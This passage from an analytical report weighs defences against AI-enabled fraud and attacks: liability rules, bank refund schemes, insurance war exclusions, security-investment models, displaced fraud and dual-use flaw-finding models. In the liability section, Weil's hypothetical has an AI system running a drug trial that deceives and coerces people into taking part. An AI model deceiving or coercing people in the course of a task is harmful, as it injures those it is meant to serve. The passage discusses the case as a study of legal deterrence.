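| Developer | £200,000 | Trained the model to ignore such instructions |
| All three, jointly | £200,000 | All of these |

Under joint liability, the supplier can collect the whole sum from any of the three, and whoever pays can claim a share from the others. This suits a victim who can't tell whether the fault was in the model, the product or the settings. But the developer may end up paying the share of a reckless customer who has no money.

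Under fault liability, the supplier might get nothing, because each of the three can blame the other two and the supplier would have to pay experts to examine a model it has never used. Strict liability for the deployer is cheaper to enforce because the supplier needs to show only whose agent wiped the records. The liability limit in OpenAI's contract would not bind the supplier, who never agreed to it, but it would limit what the software company could recover from OpenAI afterwards. This gives the software company a reason to choose its model carefully.

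Sometimes all three are unknown. If the attacker used a stolen access key, investigators can trace it to its owner, but the owner is also a victim, and a fault rule would make them pay only if they had guarded the key badly. If the attacker ran an open-weight model with no agent identifier on a server rented under a false name, investigators can trace the attack only to the company that rented out the server.

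### Strict liability for AI developers

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, makes the most ambitious case for liability. Weil argues that developers impose risks on strangers who never agreed to them, and have too little reason to reduce those risks if they don't pay for them. Weil would use tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, to make developers pay for the harm.

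Negligence is inadequate for this purpose. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the underlying research, explains that the victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that American law does not count leaving the system unbuilt as one. A developer that followed every customary practice could therefore cause a disaster and owe nothing. Strict liability would make the developer pay, which would also give it a reason to develop new precautions.

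The first difficulty is insolvency. A developer with $10 billion of assets has the same amount to lose from a $10 billion accident as from a $1 trillion one, so ordinary damages don't make it pay for the difference. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each participant, or $2 billion in all.

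This award is 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. At nine times, the developer would pay $90 million, or 4.5 per cent of the expected harm. Weil admits that courts dislike high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. He prefers legislation to waiting for judges, but a statute might not override a constitutional limit.

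Even $2 billion may be too little, because a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would discount that sum by the chance of causing such an accident and losing in court. If that chance were one in ten, the expected payment would be $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to bring it back up to $2 billion. This is the same as the deterrence condition, with the chance of a lawsuit in place of the chance of capture. Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if minor accidents rarely precede major ones. A developer might also fix the small failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk, so Weil wants the size of the award to reflect how closely those failures are connected to that risk.

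Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough capital to do without it could not deploy the model. This would give the insurer, a second and more cautious company, control over the decision. But in 2026 the largest specialist AI policies covered up to $50 million, so a developer would need 40 of them to cover one $2 billion award. Until insurers can offer more, the requirement would either be too low to cover a disaster or stop most developers from deploying advanced models. Weil might not mind the second result, but legislators should debate it as a ban because that would be its practical effect.

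Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove who caused the harm. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than the harms of climate change. That is plausible for the drug trial, where a known company ran a known system, but much less plausible when a criminal uses a model to write a fraudulent letter. If three providers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, and the letter could have come from any of them, the victim can't show that any one provider was more likely than not the source.

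California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not tell which manufacturer had made it. The court allowed damages to be divided among manufacturers by market share. On that basis, a £100,000 fraud would cost the three AI providers £50,000, £30,000 and £20,000. But the manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas some AI models refuse criminal requests much more reliably than others, so a careful provider would pay for fraud committed with a less careful provider's model. The EU's new product liability rules let courts presume causation in some technically difficult cases, which helps victims who already know whom to sue.

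Liability is harder still to apply to open-weight models. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists modified one of its open models to build a biological weapon, but not if Chinese laboratories learned from the model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system then caused harm. Weil concludes that open releases may need direct regulation. The publisher of an open model may also be abroad, and Weil doubts that a treaty to enforce foreign judgments is feasible.

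Even a perfect liability law for American developers would therefore affect criminals' choice of tools only until an open model could do the same job, which in late 2026 usually happened within months. The law would still give those developers good reason to control their own agents.

Weil wrote partly in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. They worry that strict liability could discourage innovation and that courts move too slowly. Weil replies that government can subsidise the benefits of AI directly, and that a statute can settle the rules before the first accident. The second reply is only partly convincing, because legislatures are also slow.

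### How British banks came to repay fraud victims

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks people into sending money themselves, perhaps for a car that doesn't exist. Authentication can't prevent this, because the real customer logs in with their own key. Many British banks refunded some victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, the code's members refunded 68 per cent of losses, while other payment firms refunded only 17 per cent.

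Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Banks can also refuse to refund customers who took too little care, unless a vulnerability left them unable to protect themselves.

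Banks can refund victims without identifying the fraudster. The payment record shows which two banks were involved, and the victim's bank only has to decide whether the payment was a scam. This takes some work because many claims are ordinary disputes with genuine traders or fall outside the reimbursement rule for other reasons. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), customers made about 438,300 claims in the rule's first 18 months, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks settled 82 per cent of claims within five business days and refunded 88 per cent of the money lost in qualifying cases.

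The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which compared the rule's first year with 2023 for payments over the main instant-transfer system.

| Measure | Before the rule | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost, by date of the scam | 2023 average | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
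| Share of all losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

Figures from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade association, seem to contradict this. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows losses rising from £459.7 million in 2023 to £484.0 million in 2024 and £576.4 million in 2025. But UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so many claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule. UK Finance's figures also include international payments and larger businesses.

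Delayed reports don't explain everything, however. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) cites UK Finance figures showing that authorised fraud cases rose by 25 per cent and losses by 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. About 69 per cent of the cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice soon after paying. Authorised fraud was therefore growing again in the rule's second year, even if part of the growth was outside the rule's scope.

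Frontier Economics cannot isolate the rule's effect because it applied to every firm at once. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23 per cent at most. This fits the theory that firms with more to lose took more care, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway. The interviews are better evidence. One firm outside the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in a new programme that included holding risky payments and monitoring incoming money.

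The financial case for the rule is less clear. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, and losses to international scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that whole rise, and scams not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, its net effect was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics thinks the net effect is probably positive because fraud would otherwise have grown.

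Splitting refunds equally between the victim's bank and the receiving bank gave receiving banks their first strong reason to look for criminals' accounts. But if a control costs the victim's bank £2 million and prevents £3 million of refunds, that bank saves only £1.5 million, so it may not buy the control even though the two banks together would gain.

UK Finance wants technology and telecommunications companies to share the responsibility. It says that 66 per cent of cases in 2025 began online and 17 per cent through telecommunications, though these cases accounted for only 32 and 28 per cent of losses. The banks would benefit from this change, but the argument has merit wherever a platform can remove a fraudulent advertisement more cheaply than a bank can stop the payments that follow.

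### NotPetya and war exclusions

Insurance can depend on attribution in the opposite way, because the victim can lose money if somebody identifies the attacker. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and then across the world. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018, the US and Britain blamed the Russian military.

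The drug company Merck lost the use of more than 40,000 computers and put its losses at $1.4 billion. Its property insurance covered damage to data but excluded hostile or warlike action by a government or its agents, and several insurers cited that exclusion in refusing to pay. The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, over more than $100 million, and the two settled in 2022.

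Merck won in a New Jersey court in December 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and that an attack through commercial accounting software did not qualify, even if the Russian government was behind it, as the insurers claimed. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

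Insurers have since rewritten their exclusions. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required specialist cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and to set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. Under model clauses from 2021, attribution depended mainly on whether the government of the country containing the damaged computers had blamed another state. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on its own reasonable inference.

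Such a clause makes a hospital's cover depend on a political decision. A government may stay silent to protect its sources or avoid a diplomatic quarrel, or it may name a state years later. If an AI company such as Anthropic says it believes a group is state-sponsored, an insurer may cite that as grounds for a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, although no court has tested the evidence. A hospital buying insurance against AI-enabled attacks should ask who decides whether an attack came from a state, who has to prove it, and whether the insurer pays in the meantime.

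### Naming North Korea for the Binance theft

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. About two days later, the FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). This was a success by the standards of technical attribution, but it did not make North Korea answerable in court.

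Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. Countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, including North Korea, lose that immunity for acts such as killing and hostage-taking, but not for theft. Winning a case does not guarantee payment. In 2018 an American judge ordered North Korea to pay $501 million over the death of Otto Warmbier, a student it had imprisoned. North Korea never appeared in court, and his family had to search for North Korean assets in other countries.

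In the deterrence condition, *q* was close to 100 per cent but *A* was close to zero. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes a long series of thefts that the FBI had already attributed to the same group, TraderTraitor, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The average reported loss per North Korean attack on cryptocurrency companies rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. Public naming and sanctions may have prevented some thefts but did not make theft unprofitable.

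Responses that needed less attribution achieved more. Investigators and cryptocurrency companies froze about $3 billion by following the coins from one address to the next, without needing to know who controlled the addresses. Binance replaced the stolen coins from its reserves, so its customers did not have to wait for anyone to catch the thieves.

Freezing the rest was difficult because the laundering was automated. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. An exchange could clear a wallet and receive stolen coins from it a few hours later.

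Knowing which state was responsible may also have done little to help investigators find who held the money by then. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. Governments can still put duties on the exchanges where launderers turn coins into ordinary money. In response to the FBI's request, however, several platforms said that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions. Where that is true, there is no firm to hold liable as an intermediary, and protection has to come from preventing the theft.

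## Cost, side effects and displaced attacks

A defence can pass the other four tests and still cost more than the harm it prevents. Its full cost has four parts:

- direct spending on equipment, software and skilled people
- the burden on honest users, who lose time, privacy or access to something useful
- help to attackers, who may learn from the defence or misuse its tools
- displaced harm, when attackers move to a less protected target or method

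Suppose a bank adds a 15-second check to 20 million payments a year. The check stops £10 million of fraud against the bank's customers, but criminals shift £4 million of it to customers of other banks.

| Item | In the bank's accounts | For the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevented | £10m | £6m |
| Equipment and staff | £2m | £2m |
| Customers' time (83,000 hours at £12) | Not counted | £1m |
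| 20,000 legitimate payments blocked, at £20 each | Not counted | £0.4m |
| Net benefit | £8m | £2.6m |

The check is worth having whichever figure is used. But a funder who used the bank's figure to compare the check with a defence worth £5 million to the whole country would make the wrong choice.

The total cost of a defence is separate from who pays for it and whether they can afford it. A security team that costs £300,000 a year and saves a hospital £1 million is good value, but a hospital with £50,000 to spare can't hire it. A government grant would make the team affordable by changing who pays, but the team would still cost £300,000. Making banks refund fraud victims moves the loss from customers to banks, and reduces the total only if the banks then prevent more fraud. Insurers return most of their premiums to customers as claims, so the cost of insurance to society is mainly the insurer's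 administration and the return on its capital.

| Defence | Burden on honest users | Help to attackers | Where attacks may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Customers who lose a key lose access | Stored identity documents are worth stealing | Weaker logins, or tricking the real customer |
| Liability | Firms may withdraw useful products | Little | Products whose makers are beyond the courts' reach |
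| Insurance | Audits and questionnaires | Ransom payments finance more attacks | Policyholders known to pay ransoms |
| Defensive staffing | Staff block some legitimate work | Published fixes reveal flaws | Organisations with smaller teams |

### The Gordon and Loeb model

Economists usually start from a model by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list, and chooses the spending *z* that maximises

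(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

Here *v* is the chance that an attack would succeed without extra spending, and *S* is that chance after the firm spends *z*. *L* is the loss from a breach, multiplied by the chance that anybody attacks. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

For example, let *S* = *v*/(0.00001*z* + 1), with *v* = 0.5 and *L* = $2 million. The expected loss without extra spending is $1 million. The best *z* satisfies (0.00001*z* + 1)² = 0.00001*vL* = 10, so *z* is about $216,000.

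| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 25% | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| $216,000 | 15.8% | $316,000 | $532,000 |
| $368,000 | 10.7% | $214,000 | $582,000 |
| $900,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

Spending $900,000 makes a breach ten times less likely, yet leaves the firm no better off than if it had done nothing.

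Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss for two families of functions. The first is *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β*, where *α* is positive and *β* is at least 1. The example uses this family with *β* = 1, which lowers the ceiling to 25 per cent. The second is *S* = *v*^(*αz*+1), which makes highly exposed information very expensive to protect. With *α* = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, a firm should spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe, or above about 0.7, because the money would achieve too little.

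Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling of 37 per cent of the expected loss holds for every function with diminishing returns. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it doesn't, by constructing functions that meet all of the original conditions and justify spending close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition, that the second derivative is continuous, raises this to almost 100 per cent. For example, suppose that each dollar reduces the risk by nearly the same amount until the risk is gone, and that removing it entirely costs $990,000. A firm with an expected loss of $1 million should then spend nearly the whole $990,000. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) notes that the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the 37 per cent rule to many more functions, but the rule can fail when Lelarge's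 assumptions don't hold.

The rule is a poor guide for a defence that protects nobody until it is complete. Replacing an old cryptographic algorithm is worthwhile if it costs £6 million and prevents £10 million of expected harm. An agency following the rule would spend only £3.7 million and still accept forged signatures. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, which are among the main reasons for worrying about advanced AI.

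Their original model includes only the firm's own loss, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension that also includes harm to other people. If a breach in the example would also cost customers $6 million, the best level of spending for the firm and its customers together is about $532,000, but a firm that ignores its customers' losses will still spend $216,000. Murphy and Stone note that firms are rarely liable for the harm that leaked data does to others. Making them liable for it would give them a reason to spend the other $316,000.

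### When attackers respond to defensive spending

Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but criminals choose targets partly by how well protected they are. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who can choose. In that model, a defender may rationally spend up to the whole potential loss, and Gordon and Loeb's figure is too low in a broad range of cases.

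*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) separates two things a defender can buy. Discovery means finding and fixing a flaw before an attacker uses it, and repair means ending a compromise after the attacker gets in. The defender commits to both before the attacker decides how hard to search for a flaw.

If the defender finds flaws at a rate *d* per month and the attacker at a rate *x*, the attacker gets there first with probability *x*/(*x* + *d*). A successful attacker keeps access for 1/*r* months on average, where *r* is the repair rate. When the attacker picks the most profitable *x*, the chance of a compromise is

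1 − √(*dr*/*θ*)

as long as *dr* is less than *θ*. If *dr* is at least *θ*, searching doesn't pay and the attacker gives up. The threshold *θ* is what a month of access is worth to the attacker, divided by the cost of searching at a rate of one flaw a month.

Suppose *d* and *r* are both 1 and *θ* is 4. The chance of a compromise is 50 per cent, and doubling both rates would deter the attacker completely. If AI then halved the cost of searching, *θ* would rise to 8 and the doubled rates would no longer be enough.

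Deterrence may also cost more than it saves. Suppose a month of compromise costs the defender £8 million, and that initially *d* = *r* = 1 and *θ* = 4. Full deterrence is then worth buying if raising the discovery rate by one costs at most £1 million, or if raising the repair rate by one costs at most £250,000. When *θ* is 8, these limits fall to £500,000 and £62,500. Cheaper attacks therefore make deterrence harder to achieve and harder to justify.

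If neither price is low enough, the defender should accept some compromises. The table applies Majumdar and Chavan's formulas with *θ* = 4 and a discovery price of £1.5 million.

| Price of raising the repair rate by one | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Chance of compromise | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5m | 1.72 | 1.03 | 33% | 29 days |
| £2m | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 18 days |

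When repair becomes cheaper, the defender buys more of it and saves money on discovery. The product *dr* stays the same, so compromises are just as common but end sooner. This happens only while the defender pays for both and attacks continue. If the discovery rate stays fixed, faster repair makes compromises less common because attackers gain less from each one. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, paying only for faster repair reduced the chance of compromise from 50 to 36 per cent.

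In another example, attacks were so cheap that the best plan put all the extra money into repair. The expected time under compromise was 62 per cent lower than for a defender who could buy only discovery. As agents make attacks cheaper, repair teams may deserve a larger share of the budget. However, the numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that harm grows with the length of the compromise. That is realistic when an attack stops a hospital from admitting patients, but not when a thief copies all its records in the first hour.

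Attackers can also adapt to the defences in place. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models how this reduces the return on defensive AI. Attackers invest in evading detection when a bank becomes good at detecting attacks, and flood it with alerts when it becomes good at sorting them. The more of a defence the bank has installed, the more attackers gain by defeating it. A trial against last year's attacks is therefore likely to overestimate how well a new defence will work.

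### Chip cards and displaced fraud

In the mid-2000s, British banks replaced the magnetic stripe and signature with a chip and a PIN. A thief can copy a stripe, but a chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copy much harder to use. Card-not-present fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details online or by telephone, doesn't require a copy of the card. The figures for 2004 come from Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK*, and the later ones from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*.

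| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card-not-present fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £150.8m |
| 2006 | £98.6m | £212.7m |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m |

Counterfeit fraud fell, rose above its starting level, and then fell much further. Criminals could still copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the counterfeit in countries without chip cards, according to a summary held by NCJRS, the US government's library of criminal justice research. Some fraud therefore moved abroad as well as online.

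By 2010, annual counterfeit losses were £82 million lower than in 2004, and card-not-present losses were £76 million higher. If all of that increase was displaced fraud, the net saving was only £6 million. But online shopping was growing quickly, and ITPro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* reports that the payment industry's own body gave this as one reason for the rise. If displacement accounts for half of the increase, the net saving was £44 million. Chips saved more than this if counterfeit fraud would have kept growing without them, as it might have. Displaced fraud also need not be permanent, since card-not-present losses fell by 31 per cent between 2008 and 2010.

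Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* puts the cost of chip and PIN at £1 billion to £2 billion. Losses at British retailers fell by £146.7 million between 2004 and 2006, according to NCJRS. If that saving had continued every year, the system would have taken 7 to 14 years to pay for itself, or longer if displaced fraud is subtracted from the saving. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that the banks invested in chips because they bore most losses from payments in shops. Losses from remote payments fell on many merchants, each with less reason to pay for a solution.

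The United States began moving to chip cards in 2015, and the evidence that this displaced fraud from in-person to remote payments is mixed. Federal Reserve (2018) figures show that in-person fraud fell from 12.17 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 9.34 cents in 2016, while remote fraud rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents and the overall rate hardly changed. But *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) finds no such jump for debit cards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the remote fraud rate for debit cards rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents in the two years before the change, and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it.

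Hayashi suggests that American merchants already had good tools against remote fraud, and that criminals had little reason to switch to it. The new chip cards still had magnetic stripes, and many payments needed no PIN. On the networks carrying those payments, counterfeit fraud had not declined by 2021, and card issuers' losses from in-person fraud fell while those of merchants and cardholders rose (Hayashi, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, 2025). Even in 2023, in-person fraud on these networks cost 14.2 cents per $100, compared with 0.7 cents for cards in the European Economic Area (Hayashi, *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, 2026). Low displacement therefore doesn't prove that a defence works, because it may displace few attacks simply by stopping few.

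Which?, a British consumer organisation, reports that one-time passcodes for online purchases also deterred card fraudsters only briefly, and that cases rose by 13 per cent to a record 3.2 million in 2025. Losses from remote purchases rose by only 3 per cent, to £423.5 million, according to Computer Weekly, so the average loss per case fell by about 9 per cent.

Displaced attacks can do more harm than the original attacks would have. If a defence prevents 100 attacks on banks that would have cost £10,000 each, it saves £1 million. If 40 of those attacks move to small clinics and cost £30,000 each, they do £1.2 million of harm. General-purpose AI agents make such moves easier, because an attacker doesn't have to learn new skills to change targets.

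### Anti-money-laundering checks

Rules against money laundering require banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, so that criminals can't easily use their profits. In 2020, the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that these rules cost firms about $300 billion a year worldwide, while authorities recovered about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money. On those figures, compliance costs about 100 times the amount recovered, and criminals keep 99.9 per cent of their income.

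The main objection to this comparison is that the rules are also meant to deter crime and provide evidence for prosecutions, and the amount of money recovered measures neither effect. If the checks prevented $300 billion of harm a year, they would pay for themselves without recovering anything. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm they prevent, and Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the data were too poor to evaluate the system properly. The lack of data weakens Pol's conclusion but doesn't support the opposite one. Remarkably, governments have imposed these large costs for decades without finding out how much harm the checks prevent.

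Honest customers bear part of the burden of money-laundering checks because launderers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a bank's million customers launder money, and its software flags 90 of them along with 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags about 10,000 honest customers, or 111 for every launderer it flags. If each investigation costs £50, the bank spends about £5,600 per launderer found, and the honest customers may face delayed payments or closed accounts. Banks have also dropped charities and money-transfer firms that cost more to check than they earned the bank.

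A similar rule for customers of AI services would have the same problem. A government couldn't tell from the number of closed accounts how many attacks the rule had prevented, or how many of those customers had switched to an open-weight model. It could learn more by introducing the rule for some services first and comparing the results.

### Defensive tools that also help attackers

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Suppose it can find 100 flaws in a program, and attackers would have found and exploited ten of them without it. If only the program's maker has the model and fixes every flaw, all ten attacks are prevented. Now suppose everyone has the model, and users install 60 of the fixes before attackers are ready. If attackers exploit half of the remaining 40 flaws, the number of attacks doubles to 20. At that rate, the model reduces attacks only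 if users install more than 80 of the fixes in time.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work through Project Glasswing. This created a natural experiment in which defenders had the tool first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the flaws these firms disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

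The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 per firm each month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4 per cent. Much of this fall is due to the larger number of disclosures. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 and the total rises to 2,500, the share drops from 1.4 to 0.56 per cent even if attackers still exploit 14. Mosk finds no change in the number exploited, which suggests that the extra disclosures did not cause extra attacks, the main worry about them.

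The programme also changed where outside researchers worked. These researchers, who had no access to the model, are paid to search companies' software for flaws. Those who had previously worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. This displacement was useful because skilled people moved to software that the model had not examined.

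The results come from a period when access was restricted, and they may not hold once attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic also chose the participants, which were unusually capable firms. Mosk could observe when these firms released fixes but not when users installed them. The restriction also left people who use the excluded firms' software with less protection.

Defenders can't avoid the problem just by attacking their own systems first. Bono points out that an attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, whereas a defender must develop a fix that is safe to install on working systems.

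### Free riders and shared defences

Some defences protect people who did not contribute to them. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) observes that millions of people benefit from open-source software, but only a small fraction contribute code or report bugs. Warnings about new attacks are similar, because one company can use a warning without leaving less of it for others.

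Suppose 100 companies could share a warning service that costs £1 million a year and saves each of them £50,000. Together they would save £5 million, but none would buy the service alone. If they split the cost, each pays £10,000 and gains £40,000 overall. A company that hears the warnings without paying gains the full £50,000, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

*Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) compares cybersecurity with vaccination and disease surveillance, which governments fund because markets provide too little of them. The comparison fits open-source software fixes better than warning services, because maintainers can't exclude anyone from a published fix. A warning service can exclude companies that don't pay, which helps it raise money, although small firms may then go without.

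Bono argues that firms spend too much on private defence and too little on shared detection. Suppose a company pays £60,000 for a filter that saves it £100,000 but moves £80,000 of that harm to its neighbours. The company gains £40,000, while the companies as a group lose £40,000. Shared detection avoids this because what one defender learns helps the others recognise the same attacker. In Bono's model, complete sharing between the protected systems stops defence from weakening as their number grows. Bono argues from the model that firms overspend, but did not derive this result for many competing defenders.

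It also conflicts with the extension of Gordon and Loeb's model, in which firms spend too little because they ignore harm to others. Both effects exist, and which is larger depends on the defence. Private buyers are likely to spend too much on a filter that sends criminals to the next bank and too little on a backup that keeps a water supply running. The poorly defended firms that Murphy and Stone describe spend too little on both kinds of defence. Public or charitable money therefore achieves the most when it funds defences that stop attacks instead of redirecting them, and that nobody has enough reason to buy alone. Fixing a widely used open-source library is a good example, because once its users have installed the fix, attackers can't switch to a less protected user of that library.

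## Combining the tests into a ranking

The table below collects the verdicts of the previous sections, with a separate row wherever two versions of a defence performed differently.

| Defence | Autonomous agents | Speed | Many domains | Attribution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication: device-bound keys | Hold at login, not at account recovery | Years to deploy, then long-lasting | Narrow | Needs none | Moderate; some attackers trick the customer instead |
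| Authentication: security questions, voice checks | Fail or weaken | In place, but quickly out of date | Narrow | Needs none | Low, apart from growing losses |
| Authentication: agent identifiers | Help with honest agents; criminals omit them | Standards unfinished | Most online services | Helps to supply it | Unknown |
| Liability: the attacker | Weak, since agents fear nothing | Law exists; changes take years | Broad | Needs a culprit who can pay | Investigations and courts |
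| Liability: a firm in the chain, such as a bank | Holds, since the firm has money to lose | Years to pass | Only where such a firm exists | Needs the firm, not the attacker | Roughly break-even for British bank refunds |
| Liability: the AI developer, without proof of fault | Holds for its own agents, not for open models | Years to pass | Broad, until the developer is bankrupt | Needs the model's origin | Firms may withdraw useful products |
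| Insurance: the policyholder's own losses | Pays, but past claims are a poor guide to price | Terms change yearly | Weak if everyone claims at once | Needs none, unless state attacks are excluded | Administration and capital; ransoms fund attacks |
| Insurance: claims by other people | Only as good as the liability rule | Yearly, once the law exists | Many AI exclusions | Same as the claim | Administration and capital |
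| Staffing: people alone | Fails, since attacks outnumber staff | Days to redirect | Broad within computing | Needs none | A salary for each analyst |
| Staffing: people with good software | Holds if software settles nearly every case | Days, if staff are free | Broad, but shared tools fail together | Needs none | Lower per case; mistakes cost more |

Liability has no single place in this table because a claim against a thief needs a culprit with money, whereas a claim against a bank needs only the payment record. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) similarly rates four types of passkey separately when comparing logins.

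The cells also differ in how much evidence supports them. The verdict on bank refunds comes from an official evaluation of a real rule, while the verdict on staff with good software comes mostly from arithmetic about an invented bank. A single total for each row would hide that difference.

### Comparing passwords without a total

Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2012) faced a similar problem when they compared 35 login schemes in *The Quest to Replace Passwords*, and they decided not to calculate a total. They rated each scheme on 25 desirable properties: eight for ease of use, six for ease of deployment and 11 for security. A scheme could have a property, almost have it, or lack it.

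They defined the properties concretely enough for people to disagree about a rating. For example, a scheme might count as resisting guesses if an attacker allowed ten guesses per account per day could break into at most 1 per cent of accounts in a year. One author rated each scheme and the others reviewed the ratings. They then compared the ratings for each property across all the schemes, to check that "almost" meant the same thing for a fingerprint reader as for a paper list of codes.

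Every alternative to the password was worse than it on at least one property. Someone who chooses a hardware token therefore gives up some advantages to get others, and whether that makes sense depends on the account. A bank may accept the cost of the tokens, but a free website probably won't.

Bonneau and colleagues refused to add up the ratings because no fixed weights would suit every use, and because one very bad failure can rule out a scheme that does well on everything else. They also warned that finer scores could be "precisely wrong". A high count can also mislead. In their results, a card reader that banks gave to customers was the only scheme with all 11 security properties, yet other researchers had already found major flaws in it.

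Gardner (2026) reports that the framework became a de facto standard and won an award for lasting influence in May 2026. Some of its users have added up the ratings anyway. *SSH-Passkeys* (2025) gives its own login scheme 6.5 of the eight points for ease of use, which puts the scheme in the 89th percentile of those compared. It also names recovery after a loss as the scheme's largest usability problem. A weak recovery route may matter more to someone defending a bank than the other seven properties together.

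### Weights, gates and dominated options

A funder with one budget may still want to rank the defences. The most familiar method is to score each defence on each test, multiply each score by the test's weight and add the results. The scores here are invented, and a higher score for cost means a cheaper defence.

| Option | Agents | Speed | Domains | Attribution | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
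| Device-bound keys | 9 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Staff with good software | 7 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 34 |
| A poster warning of AI fraud | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

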